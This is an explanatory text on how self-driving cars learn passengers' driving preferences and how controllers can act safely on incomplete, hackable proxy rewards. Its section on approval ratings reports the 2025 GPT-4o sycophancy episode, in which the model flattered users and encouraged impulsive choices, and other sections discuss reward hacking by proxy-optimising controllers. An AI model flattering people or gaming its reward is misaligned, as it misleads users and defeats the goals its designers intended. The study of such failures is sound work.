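In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), researchers learned the weights of a driving cost from 100 lane changes recorded by cameras on a Californian motorway, then tested the result on another 53. The learned cost reproduced human driving better when it included a term for courtesy, which penalises inconvenience to other drivers. Demonstrations can therefore reveal concern for people outside the car, which a passenger's comfort setting cannot, but only after someone has thought of courtesy and written a formula for it.

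### Driving and being driven

Inverse reinforcement learning infers how people drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 15 students. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode through parts of the course as passengers in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and, without their knowledge, their own.

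The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise quirks in their own steering. They also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and they tended to mistake it for their own. On each of the four driving tasks, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they believed was their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (r = 0.86), and much less with that of their actual driving (r = 0.40).

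The p-value probably overstates the strength of the result, because the test treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. The difference was significant on only two tasks. On another, the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving, and one student, not knowing the driving was their own, complained that the car left too much room. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks.

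The screen also didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle et al., 2024) used a simulator with a motion system. Participants rode along a winding rural road with oncoming trucks, in clear weather and in rain. The simulator controlled the speed throughout, so the driving styles differed only in steering.

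| Steering style | Comfort (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Passive: gentle cornering, moves away from oncoming trucks | 8.40 |
| Keeps to the middle of the lane | 7.92 |
| Copy of the participant's own steering | 7.06 |
| Sporty | 5.80 |

Only 18% of the participants clearly recognised the copy as their own driving. The passive style's lead over the copy was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the study had two limitations. Ten of the original 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, so the results exclude the passengers who probably needed gentle driving most. The copy may also have scored badly because it reproduced clumsy driving, as half the participants had never driven a simulator before.

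In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to imitate each person's speed, following distance and lane changes on a simulated highway, instead of using exact replays. They could then make the imitation 15 points more aggressive or more cautious on a questionnaire scale that runs from 11 to 55. Of 24 people, more than a fifth preferred the more aggressive version and more than a quarter preferred the more cautious one.

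People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version above the copy, although some earlier work found that aggressive drivers want calmer cars. Schrum and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and with 24 people and so many questionnaires, some correlations would appear by chance.

The largest sample comes from a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, reported in Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). Most wanted a self-driving vehicle to drive less aggressively than they do, while those who trusted AI wanted it to drive as they do. But respondents answered without riding in a vehicle, and Basu and colleagues' study of students shows how poorly people know their own driving.

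Haselberger and colleagues describe earlier findings on which driving style people prefer as inconclusive. The evidence supports the view that people tend to want calmer driving than their own, but a sizeable minority want the opposite, so making everyone's driving style less aggressive by the same amount would not work.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a serious problem when people drive differently from how they want to be driven. Suppose someone brakes at 3 m/s² when driving but would prefer 2 m/s² as a passenger. The method would infer a comfort weight of 0.056 from their driving, less than half the 0.125 that would suit them as a passenger. More demonstrations won't correct the error, because they will show the same braking.

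### Choosing between two rides

A passenger who can't demonstrate the ride they want may still recognise it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, the probability that someone prefers ride A to ride B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))).

Here U is how good each ride is for that person, and β is how consistently they choose the better ride. At β = 0 they choose at random, and with a large β they nearly always choose the better one.

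Suppose the car offers the passenger a choice between stopping at 1 m/s² and at 3 m/s². It assigns equal probability to the three weights from the earlier mode table, sets U to minus the total cost of the stop, and assumes β = 0.5. The passenger chooses the gentler stop.

| Weight that suits the passenger | Chance of choosing the gentle stop | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (comfort) | 99% | 33% | 66% |
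| 0.125 (standard) | 35% | 33% | 23% |
| 0.056 (sport) | 16% | 33% | 11% |

The algorithm calculates the last column by multiplying each earlier belief by the chance of the observed choice, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

How much the car learns from an answer depends heavily on which options it offers. If it had offered 2 m/s² against 2.1, the three chances of choosing the gentler stop would have been 57%, 50% and 49%, and that choice would have raised the belief in "comfort" only from 33% to 37%.

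Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let the car choose its questions while driving. For each possible question, the algorithm calculates how much knowing the answer would improve the car's next action on average. It asks the best question only if this gain exceeds a threshold. Even an informative question isn't worth asking if the car would do the same thing whatever the answer. Asking can be useful when the car is stuck behind a slower one, for example, because some passengers would want to overtake and others would rather slow down.

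An online study with 22 people tested this method on a simulated highway. It compared the method with one that asks when the car is most uncertain and one that asks at random.

| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Consecutive repeats | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "The car adapted to my driving preferences" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

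The uncertainty method mostly repeated its questions, and asking fewer, better questions clearly helped. But the participants had stated their preferred speed and lane before they started, and the researchers had told them to answer consistently. The test shows that a car can learn a preference the person could have typed in. Comfort is harder to learn because passengers may not know which setting they prefer until they have felt it.

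Myers and colleagues also assume that people judge an action by all its consequences. This avoids confusing reward with value, which Marklund and colleagues warned about, if people can foresee those consequences. The method also needs people to respond immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic.

Carmakers can also collect judgements away from the road. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They took a model that had learned from ordinary recordings to plan four seconds of driving, assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, and rewarded the model for planning paths close to those in the clips.

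Five professional annotators compared plans from the original and retrained models on 199 clips, chosen because the original model had clearly departed from the intended style. On average, they judged the retrained model at least as good as the original at driving aggressively in 75% of the clips. The figure was 65% for a version that only imitated the recordings.

Li, Ren and colleagues present the method as a step towards personalised driving, but the result is closer to a new sport mode than to a car that has learned what its passenger likes. The model learned a single style that the researchers had defined, and the annotators judged whether a path looked aggressive enough rather than whether they would like to be in the car.

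### Tuning comfort without measuring it

The best evidence that a system can learn what is comfortable from users' comparisons comes from exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear to help them walk. *POLAR* (2022) describes the relationship between gait settings and the wearer's comfort as poorly understood, so a designer can't write a reward for comfort. Wearers can't easily demonstrate the ideal gait either, because the frame moves their legs, but they can say which of two gaits feels better.

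*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used wearers' preferences to tune the gait of the Atalante exoskeleton, which can walk without crutches. The wearer tries gaits that an algorithm picks from a precomputed library and says which they prefer. The algorithm then concentrates on the kinds of gait the wearer likes. It narrowed the library to small regions of preferred gaits.

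A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), tuned more settings at once with six able-bodied people. The researchers then checked which formulas could have predicted the participants' choices. Some people consistently preferred gaits that stay balanced throughout the step and others preferred gaits that rely on momentum, so opposite measures of stability predicted their choices. A single comfort formula would have tuned the gait in the wrong direction for some of them, just as a penalty on jerk might have the wrong effect for many of de Winkel and colleagues' participants.

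Wearers can also adjust the settings themselves. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* describes a study by Ingraham and colleagues (2022) in which people walking in an ankle exoskeleton adjusted the strength and timing of its push without seeing the values. They reliably found their preferred settings by feel. In the later paper's own study, 11 people used a thumbstick to tune four settings of a hip exoskeleton.

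For comfort, the most important unknown is how sensor readings relate to what the person feels. These methods don't require anyone to specify that relationship, because the person gives feedback on each setting they try. The methods also give optimisation little opportunity to exploit errors, because the choice is among gaits that the wearer can try before settling on one.

Learning from user feedback can still produce settings that the user likes less than the original ones. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one person who compared settings for a prosthetic ankle, trying each for 23 seconds. After the search, this person tried the resulting settings, a generic controller and the starting settings, and ranked the starting settings first. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but the check took little effort. A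 car that had adapted to its passenger could offer the same check by letting them try the old settings again.

Preference may also be a poor guide to what is good for someone. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* says it is not known whether users prefer settings that benefit them in the long term. A passenger who enjoys brisk cornering for five minutes may regret choosing it after an hour.

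A car is harder to tune from user feedback than an exoskeleton. An exoskeleton's wearer repeats the same step, so two gaits are easy to compare, whereas a car passenger meets different traffic at every junction and may wait minutes for a comparable stop. Preferences also change with the situation. In Basu and colleagues' study, the gap between preferred and actual style depended on the task (p = 0.010), and Haselberger and colleagues' sporty style scored 6.25 for comfort in clear weather but 5.34 in rain. A single set of weights learned on dry roads would therefore be wrong in the rain.

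### When the user takes over

A person who presses the brake shows, without being asked, that they prefer their own action to what the car was about to do. This feedback also identifies where the car went wrong more precisely than a questionnaire can.

A takeover alone does not show why the driver intervened. Drivers take over because the car is driving roughly, because it has missed a turning, or because they are bored. Li, Ren and colleagues used takeovers to find the situations in which driving style matters. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used only those related to style.

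Missing attributes cause a deeper problem. Suppose the car is passing parked vehicles at a steady 15 m/s, and its reward covers only trip time and squared acceleration. The person at the wheel sees a child between two of the vehicles. They brake to 10 m/s at 2 m/s², then speed up again at the same rate. This costs 0.83 seconds and adds 20 to the summed squared acceleration. The total cost, compared with driving straight on, is

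0.83 + 20w.

The correction is both slower and rougher than the original plan, so it is worse at every weight. The algorithm can still use the Bradley–Terry formula, again with β = 0.5 and the three weights equally likely at the start.

| Weight | Extra cost of the correction | Chance of the correction | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (comfort) | 10.8 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.125 (standard) | 3.3 | 16% | 36% |
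| 0.056 (sport) | 1.9 | 27% | 63% |

If someone slowed down for a child, the algorithm would infer that this person probably doesn't mind hard braking, and their car would then brake harder at every stop.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to detect such cases. The robot estimates how well its attributes can explain each correction, and learns little from a correction that even the best weights explain badly. In the example, this means estimating β as well as w. At β = 0 the correction has a 50% chance, higher than any figure in the table. The best explanation is therefore that the person's action had nothing to do with time or smoothness, so the weights do not change.

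Ignoring the correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong objective, but the robot also fails to learn what the person wanted. In the later paper *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu and colleagues let the person teach the robot the missing attribute. For example, someone who wants a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop can guide the arm from directly above the laptop to a safe distance. The robot learns a function whose value falls along such paths, then adds it to the reward as a new attribute with its own weight.

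This is the only method described so far that lets users add to the list of attributes. It would be awkward in a car, because a passenger can't move a child or a cyclist through a series of positions. They could perhaps rank recorded scenes from alarming to harmless instead. The new attribute also has to be a function of something the robot records. If a passenger brakes because they feel sick and the car keeps no record of recent motion, it can't learn the right attribute.

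If a user doesn't correct the car, that is weak evidence of approval. Half of the phone users whose answers Horn and colleagues analysed had barely noticed the car's movements, and a passenger in a taxi without pedals can't correct its braking. If a company rewarded its cars for avoiding takeovers, it would partly be rewarding them for driving people who weren't paying attention.

### When approval becomes the target

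Ratings require the least effort from the user, who only has to press a button at the end. An algorithm can add the rating directly to the reward, without a formula for what the user liked. The rating then becomes a proxy reward itself, and optimising it can lead to behaviour that people don't want, just as optimising average speed does.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

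OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Tests before release did not stop the sycophantic version. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that training had increased.

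OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the feedback buttons, so how much they contributed is uncertain. The case is still good evidence of the mechanism. The ratings rewarded agreeable answers and omitted a competing factor, honest criticism.

Ride ratings also miss some safety risks. In Horn and colleagues' study, riders gave all three braking profiles high marks, although some called the hardest one risky in interviews. A car trained on those ratings would have had almost no incentive to avoid that profile. Passengers might also give high marks to a driver who saves them time by speeding past a school.

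However, ratings can reflect differences that people don't consciously notice. Only 15% of Haselberger and colleagues' participants saw clear differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming trucks. Yet when the researchers asked participants at fixed points on the road how relaxed they felt, oncoming trucks lowered the scores for every style except the passive one, which moved away from the trucks most. Asking at the right moment probably made these ratings more useful than a single score at the end.

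A car could avoid asking altogether by reading the passenger's reactions. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts the balance between speed and comfort using a signal of the passenger's emotion. The researchers tested it on three invented passengers. The emotion score of one of them, Bob, is

speed − 2 × |forward acceleration| − 3 × |sideways acceleration| − 4 × motion sickness.

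Tests with invented passengers can't show whether a car could detect a real person's emotions, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which the car braked calmly or sharply, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Sharp braking for a pedestrian caused the most discomfort. The passengers' continuous ratings and skin conductance reflected the differences in comfort, but the output of facial emotion recognition software did not.

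### Feedback compared with a mode

A passenger who knows what they want and correctly chooses one of three equally likely modes gives the car log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information with one press. The comparison between stopping at 1 and at 3 m/s² gives about 0.46 bits on average, because the passenger's answer is less reliable and rules out less. The car would need at least four such answers to learn as much as from one press.

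The calculation assumes that passengers know what "standard" means and which mode suits them. The students in Basu and colleagues' study would have been bad at choosing the mode that suited them if the modes had been called "like you" and "calmer than you". Comparisons don't depend on mode names, and they can identify a value between two modes. Repeated answers can also separate preferences that a mode combines. For example, a passenger may want to arrive quickly without hard braking, which none of Tesla's five profiles offers.

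| | Effort for the user | Precision | Can it reveal a missing attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | One press | Limited to the settings on offer | No |
| Demonstration | Driving as usual | High, but for driving and not for being driven | Only if a designer tests for it |
| Comparison | Several answers, each after feeling two rides | Improves with each answer | No, though inconsistent answers are a hint |
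| Takeover | Little, but the user has to pay attention | Good about when, poor about why | Yes, if the algorithm checks how well it can explain it |
| Rating | One press | Low, with one number for many events | No, though it may reflect one |

A user-selected mode works better than a learned setting when the driver's wishes change quickly. Someone who normally likes a gentle ride but is late for a train can switch to "sport" immediately. A car that learns from the driver's habits would take time to adapt, and might then wrongly keep the new style the next day. A learned setting is also harder for the driver to predict, which matters as long as the driver is liable for the car's speed.

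Demonstrations and passenger adjustments work well together. Schrum and colleagues' system starts from a copy of the person's own driving and can then make it more cautious or more aggressive. A carmaker could let passengers control this with a dial, so they could correct for the difference between how they drive and how they like to be driven.

All of this feedback comes from people in the car or from annotators the company pays. Other road users give none, although the car's driving style affects them too. In one scene that Li, Ren and colleagues show, vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle are ahead of the car, and another vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane. The original model planned to follow the road users. After training on aggressive driving, it planned to cross into the opposite lane and pass them, which the researchers describe as more efficient.

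## Acting on an objective known to be incomplete

User feedback can fill only some of the gaps in a reward. A passenger can't teach the car about something the car doesn't record, and the driver behind gives no feedback. A designer therefore has to assume that the reward is still incomplete when the car goes on sale. Several methods start from that assumption and limit how the controller pursues its proxy reward.

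### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer may give a road surface no weight because it is harmless or because they never thought of it. An ordinary controller treats both cases alike. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the controller treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and trust it only as far as the designer's test environment justifies.

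They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ̃ for the attribute totals that the controller accumulates in the design environment when it follows w̃. The probability of the candidate is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior belief, β is how reliably the designer chooses a good reward, and ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. A candidate therefore gains probability only if the written reward serves it better than the alternatives would have.

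Suppose a designer tests a car only on asphalt and gravel. In the tests, a gravel shortcut of 100 metres saves 10 seconds over an asphalt detour. The designer writes a penalty of 0.2 seconds per metre of gravel, which makes the car take the detour. Ice is on the car's list of surfaces with a penalty of zero, because the tests included no ice. Let the true penalty be either 0 or 0.2 for gravel and either 0 or 1 for ice, with all four combinations equally likely at first and all four available to the designer. With β = 0.2, the formula gives:

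| True penalty on gravel | True penalty on ice | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 6% |

The car's estimate for gravel is now fairly certain, but its estimate for ice has not changed. Any penalty on ice would have produced the same driving on roads without ice, so the zero the designer wrote for ice carries no information about the intended penalty.

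In its first winter, the car can cross 20 metres of ice or take an asphalt detour that lasts 12 seconds longer. Under the written reward, the ice carries no penalty, so the car drives across. If the car averages over the plausible rewards, weighted by probability, the ice carries a penalty of 10 seconds and the car still crosses. Averaging amounts to planning with a single set of weights, so uncertainty about the reward does not make the car more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The penalty is then 20 seconds, and the car takes the detour.

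A worst-case rule also needs a baseline for comparing plans, and the choice of baseline can change the decision. If the baseline is the detour, crossing the ice gains 12 seconds at best and loses 8 at worst, so the car takes the detour. If the baseline is crossing the ice, the detour gains 8 seconds at best and loses 12 at worst, so the car crosses the ice. The researchers tried three baselines and got the best results with average behaviour in the design environment, which for this car means ordinary driving on asphalt and gravel.

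Inverse reward design was tested on a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The test maps were 5% lava, which the design maps did not contain. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The researchers fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. Lava produced different measurements, so weights that penalised it fitted the design environment as well as the written weights did, and the robot again avoided it. The method worked much less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The inference then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the sorted squares, which is harder because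 sorting is not a linear operation. Inverse reward design can therefore account for a factor that nobody has named, provided that the factor affects the measurements used to calculate the reward.

The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The winter car would take the same detour around a new, quieter kind of asphalt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will eventually have to ask the designer in such cases.

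Passenger comfort is a worse problem for this method than ice, because the car did brake in the design environment. Suppose a designer can choose between a time-only reward, which makes the car brake at 8 m/s², and one with a comfort weight of 0.125, which makes it brake at 2 m/s². The designer watches a simulation, can't feel the braking, and chooses the time-only reward. With β = 0.5 and equal prior probabilities for the two rewards, the formula then gives a 98% probability that only time matters. It assumes that designers can judge the driving they see, but they can't judge how it feels in a simulator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors, and tests on real designers, to future work.

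More evidence from the same designer can make this worse. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them, and the method combines these rewards as independent pieces of evidence. But if a designer repeats the same mistake by writing rewards based only on time for three simulated towns, the combined formula would count it as independent evidence each time and put the probability that comfort matters at about six in a million.

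The set of candidate rewards also limits what the method can find. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the controller has a prior over the possible true rewards and can approximately update it. But a reward outside the set has a prior probability of zero, and updating leaves it at zero.

### Staying close to a known way of driving

A designer who can't list the possible rewards may still be able to identify acceptable behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues build their method on a reference policy that represents this behaviour. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind.

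To make this precise, they look at the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. The proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if, on average over these,

[(R̃ − J̃)/σ̃] × [(R − J)/σ] = r, with r > 0.

J̃ and J are the average proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

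Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the reference policy:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. To compute it, one divides the new policy's share of visits to each combination of situation and action by the reference policy's share, subtracts 1, and averages the results over the new policy's visits. χ² is zero if the two policies behave identically, and becomes very large if the new policy visits combinations that the reference policy almost never visits. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy visits combinations that the reference policy never visits.

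The bound follows from the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has a variance of 1 − r² (in standardised units) under the reference policy. A new policy can gain from this part only by changing its visit frequencies, and χ² limits the gain from a given change. If the proxy gain exceeds that limit, some of it must reflect an increase in true reward.

Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). Nobody can calculate χ² directly for a complicated controller, so the researchers train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and subtract more reward the more the new policy's behaviour appears to differ from the other's.

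In the stopping-car example, suppose people brake at 1, 2, 3 or 8 m/s² with the frequencies in the first row below. The proxy is the time lost, and the true cost, as before, combines delay and harshness in seconds. The proxy and the true cost have a correlation of 0.40.

| | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference drivers | 20% | 60% | 19% | 1% | 8.08 |
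| Proxy, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15.94 |
| Proxy, penalty for r = 0.40 | 0% | 68% | 30% | 2% | 7.86 |
| Proxy, penalty for r = 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 89% | 11% | 8.97 |
| Best possible | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.50 |

With the right penalty, the car improves on the reference drivers by 0.22 seconds. The bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.12 seconds, and 0.58 seconds was possible. The reward still doesn't account for comfort. The car mostly avoids braking at 8 m/s² because people rarely brake that hard, though it does so twice as often as they do.

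The penalty is hard to set because the designer has to know how well the proxy correlates with a true reward that nobody can write down. In the fourth row, a designer who guesses 0.95 gets a car that is worse than the drivers it started from. Goldilocks' law, the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, does not determine the right level of optimisation either.

### Factors that nobody named

The true reward in this bound can be any function of the situation and the action. It can depend on how nervous the car makes the driver behind, or on something no engineer has thought of yet. If ordinary driving does tolerably well on such a factor, a car that stays close to ordinary driving will too, within the bound. Inverse reward design can't guarantee this for a factor that its candidate rewards leave out.

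The protection depends on what the controller records. If its state does not record recent motion, χ² cannot reflect how closely hard stops follow one another, which matters for motion sickness.

The reference policy also has to be worth staying close to. Many people want a car to drive more calmly than they do, so a penalty that keeps it close to human driving can preserve braking that they dislike as passengers.

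### Comparing situations, not only actions

Developers of language models already penalise distance from a reference model, but they measure that distance by comparing action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general, because small differences in action can accumulate. A car driven 1 km/h faster than the car ahead is driven almost as a careful driver would drive it at each moment, but after a minute it is 17 metres closer. In the insulin simulator, a controller that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step eventually led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

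The choice of χ² also matters because χ² penalizes large departures from the reference policy more heavily than the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference policy, the penalty per visit is about 100 under χ² and about 4.6 under Kullback–Leibler, which grows with the logarithm of that ratio.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Both penalties use χ². The last column shows the gain in the third column as a share of the gain from training on the true reward.

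| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Covid-19 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |

The same proxies had led to disaster without a penalty, so these results are impressive. Comparing actions alone failed to beat the reference policy in two of the four tasks. The 124% figure means that training on the true reward didn't find the best policy for the tomato robot.

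In the Covid-19 task, being cautious meant missing most of the possible improvement, probably because the best policy there behaves very differently from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an even worse theoretical case, in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so a designer who insisted on the guarantee would have to keep the reference policy.

For a language model that answers single prompts, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations. In this setting, the χ² penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, slightly above the 16.81 achieved with the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

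### A test from 2026

Liu and colleagues raise two objections to these results. First, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't make that choice. Second, the trained policies still reached situations that the reference policy never visits, where the guarantee does not apply. Liu and colleagues traced this to the second network, which had received too little training to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. Training it longer considerably reduced visits to these situations.

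They also propose an alternative, which is to train for the worst reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. If P is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, the policy maximises

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

This is positive exactly when P exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), which is also when the earlier bound is positive. For a given r, the two methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements, but they rank policies differently.

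Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case result, which a designer can calculate without the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five tasks and similar true rewards. The comparison makes every method look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out runs that reached situations the reference policy had not encountered, where the worst surprises would occur. Liu and colleagues report separately how common such situations were.

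A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes. This version did best when the list of attributes was right and only the weights were wrong. When the researchers judged it by a reward that included attributes missing from training, such as the political cost of Covid-19 restrictions, it lost its advantage, while the version without a list hardly declined.

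### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model explains why attributes omitted from the proxy fall to their minimum values, also look for ways to prevent this. The most direct is to forbid the controller to change any omitted attribute. If the proxy also values the scored attributes as people would with the omitted ones at their starting levels, it equals true utility in every state the controller can reach, so raising the score also raises true utility.

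However, the rule may allow no improvement. The stopping car can save time only by braking harder, so it saves no time if its braking must not change. In the recommender example, the squares of four attributes can add up to at most 100. The point (5, 5, 5, 5) is already at that limit, so the rule allows no improvement from there. The squares at (1, 1, 5, 5) add up to only 52, so revenue and engagement can rise to 5 each without changing diversity or well-being, which raises utility from 12 to 20.

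The harder problem is to tell a controller not to change things that nobody has listed. Researchers therefore penalise changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which compares the world with how it would probably have been without the AI system. To do its job, a car has to change its passenger's location, the traffic around it and the charge in its battery. A penalty on all change would keep it parked, while penalising only some changes would require someone to list them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report no experiments on such penalties and expect them to remain hard to implement well.

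### Revising the reward at intervals

Designers can also let the controller run for a while, look at the result, and then change the proxy or switch the controller off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the controller could ruin an unscored attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one before anybody looks. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the controller is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unscored attribute only to free resources for a scored one. They rank attributes by sensitivity, the utility each adds per unit of budget. If the proxy scores the most sensitive attributes and values them as people do, then small changes that raise the score also raise utility. People can repeat this process as long as the controller changes the world slowly relative to how often they check. The guarantee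 no longer holds once the most sensitive unscored attribute matters as much as the scored ones.

In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the starting values (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so the designers score revenue and engagement. As these two rise, the sensitivities converge and become equal when all four attributes reach 5. People who know the sensitivities can therefore tell when to stop, which they could not do from the score alone.

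The strongest theorem combines both ideas. At each step, the designers score only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the controller holds the others constant. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, this process always converges to the best possible state. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers could first score revenue and well-being, which would both move to 5, and then score engagement and diversity.

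But the designers had left well-being out because they couldn't measure it. The proofs assume that people know how much every attribute matters at the moment, and the combined method requires them to score any attribute when the method reaches it. For a passenger's comfort, making these judgments is most of the problem, and the proofs and the method assume people can already make them.

The remaining advice is to check often and change little between checks. Carmakers can only partly follow it, because a software update can change a car's whole way of driving overnight. The slow-change condition excludes jumps like the sudden shift from merging to blocking the ramp in the traffic simulator.

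### Fixed limits, with choice inside them

Designers most often protect an attribute by setting a limit on it. In constrained control, the policy maximises its return subject to

expected total of attribute i ≤ dᵢ for each limited attribute.

A common way to train such a policy is to penalize each limited attribute and adjust the penalty's weight during training. The algorithm raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. The designer chooses a limit in physical units, which is usually easier to justify than a weight.

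The passenger can then choose freely below the limit. If the stopping car may not brake harder than 2.5 m/s² at a normal stop, comfort mode still brakes at 1 m/s² and standard mode at 2, but sport mode brakes at 2.5 instead of 3. Tesla's promised cap of 10% over the speed limit in Europe also lets drivers choose a profile beneath it.

Limits can conflict with each other. In a study by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a car collided more often when its acceleration was limited to a comfortable range. Lexicographic control settles such conflicts by ranking the objectives. The controller finds the policies that do best on the top objective, then picks among those by the second, and so on. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort, the car brakes as hard as it must to avoid hitting a child and gently otherwise.

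Under a strict ranking, lower-ranked objectives have almost no effect. If trip time ranks above comfort, the car brakes at 8 m/s², because braking harder always saves a little time and no two options tie. Designers can avoid this by allowing some slack on trip time. The fastest stop loses 0.94 seconds. If the car may lose up to 2 seconds more, it can brake at 2.6 m/s², about a third as hard. Designers still have to choose the amount of slack, as they did the weights.

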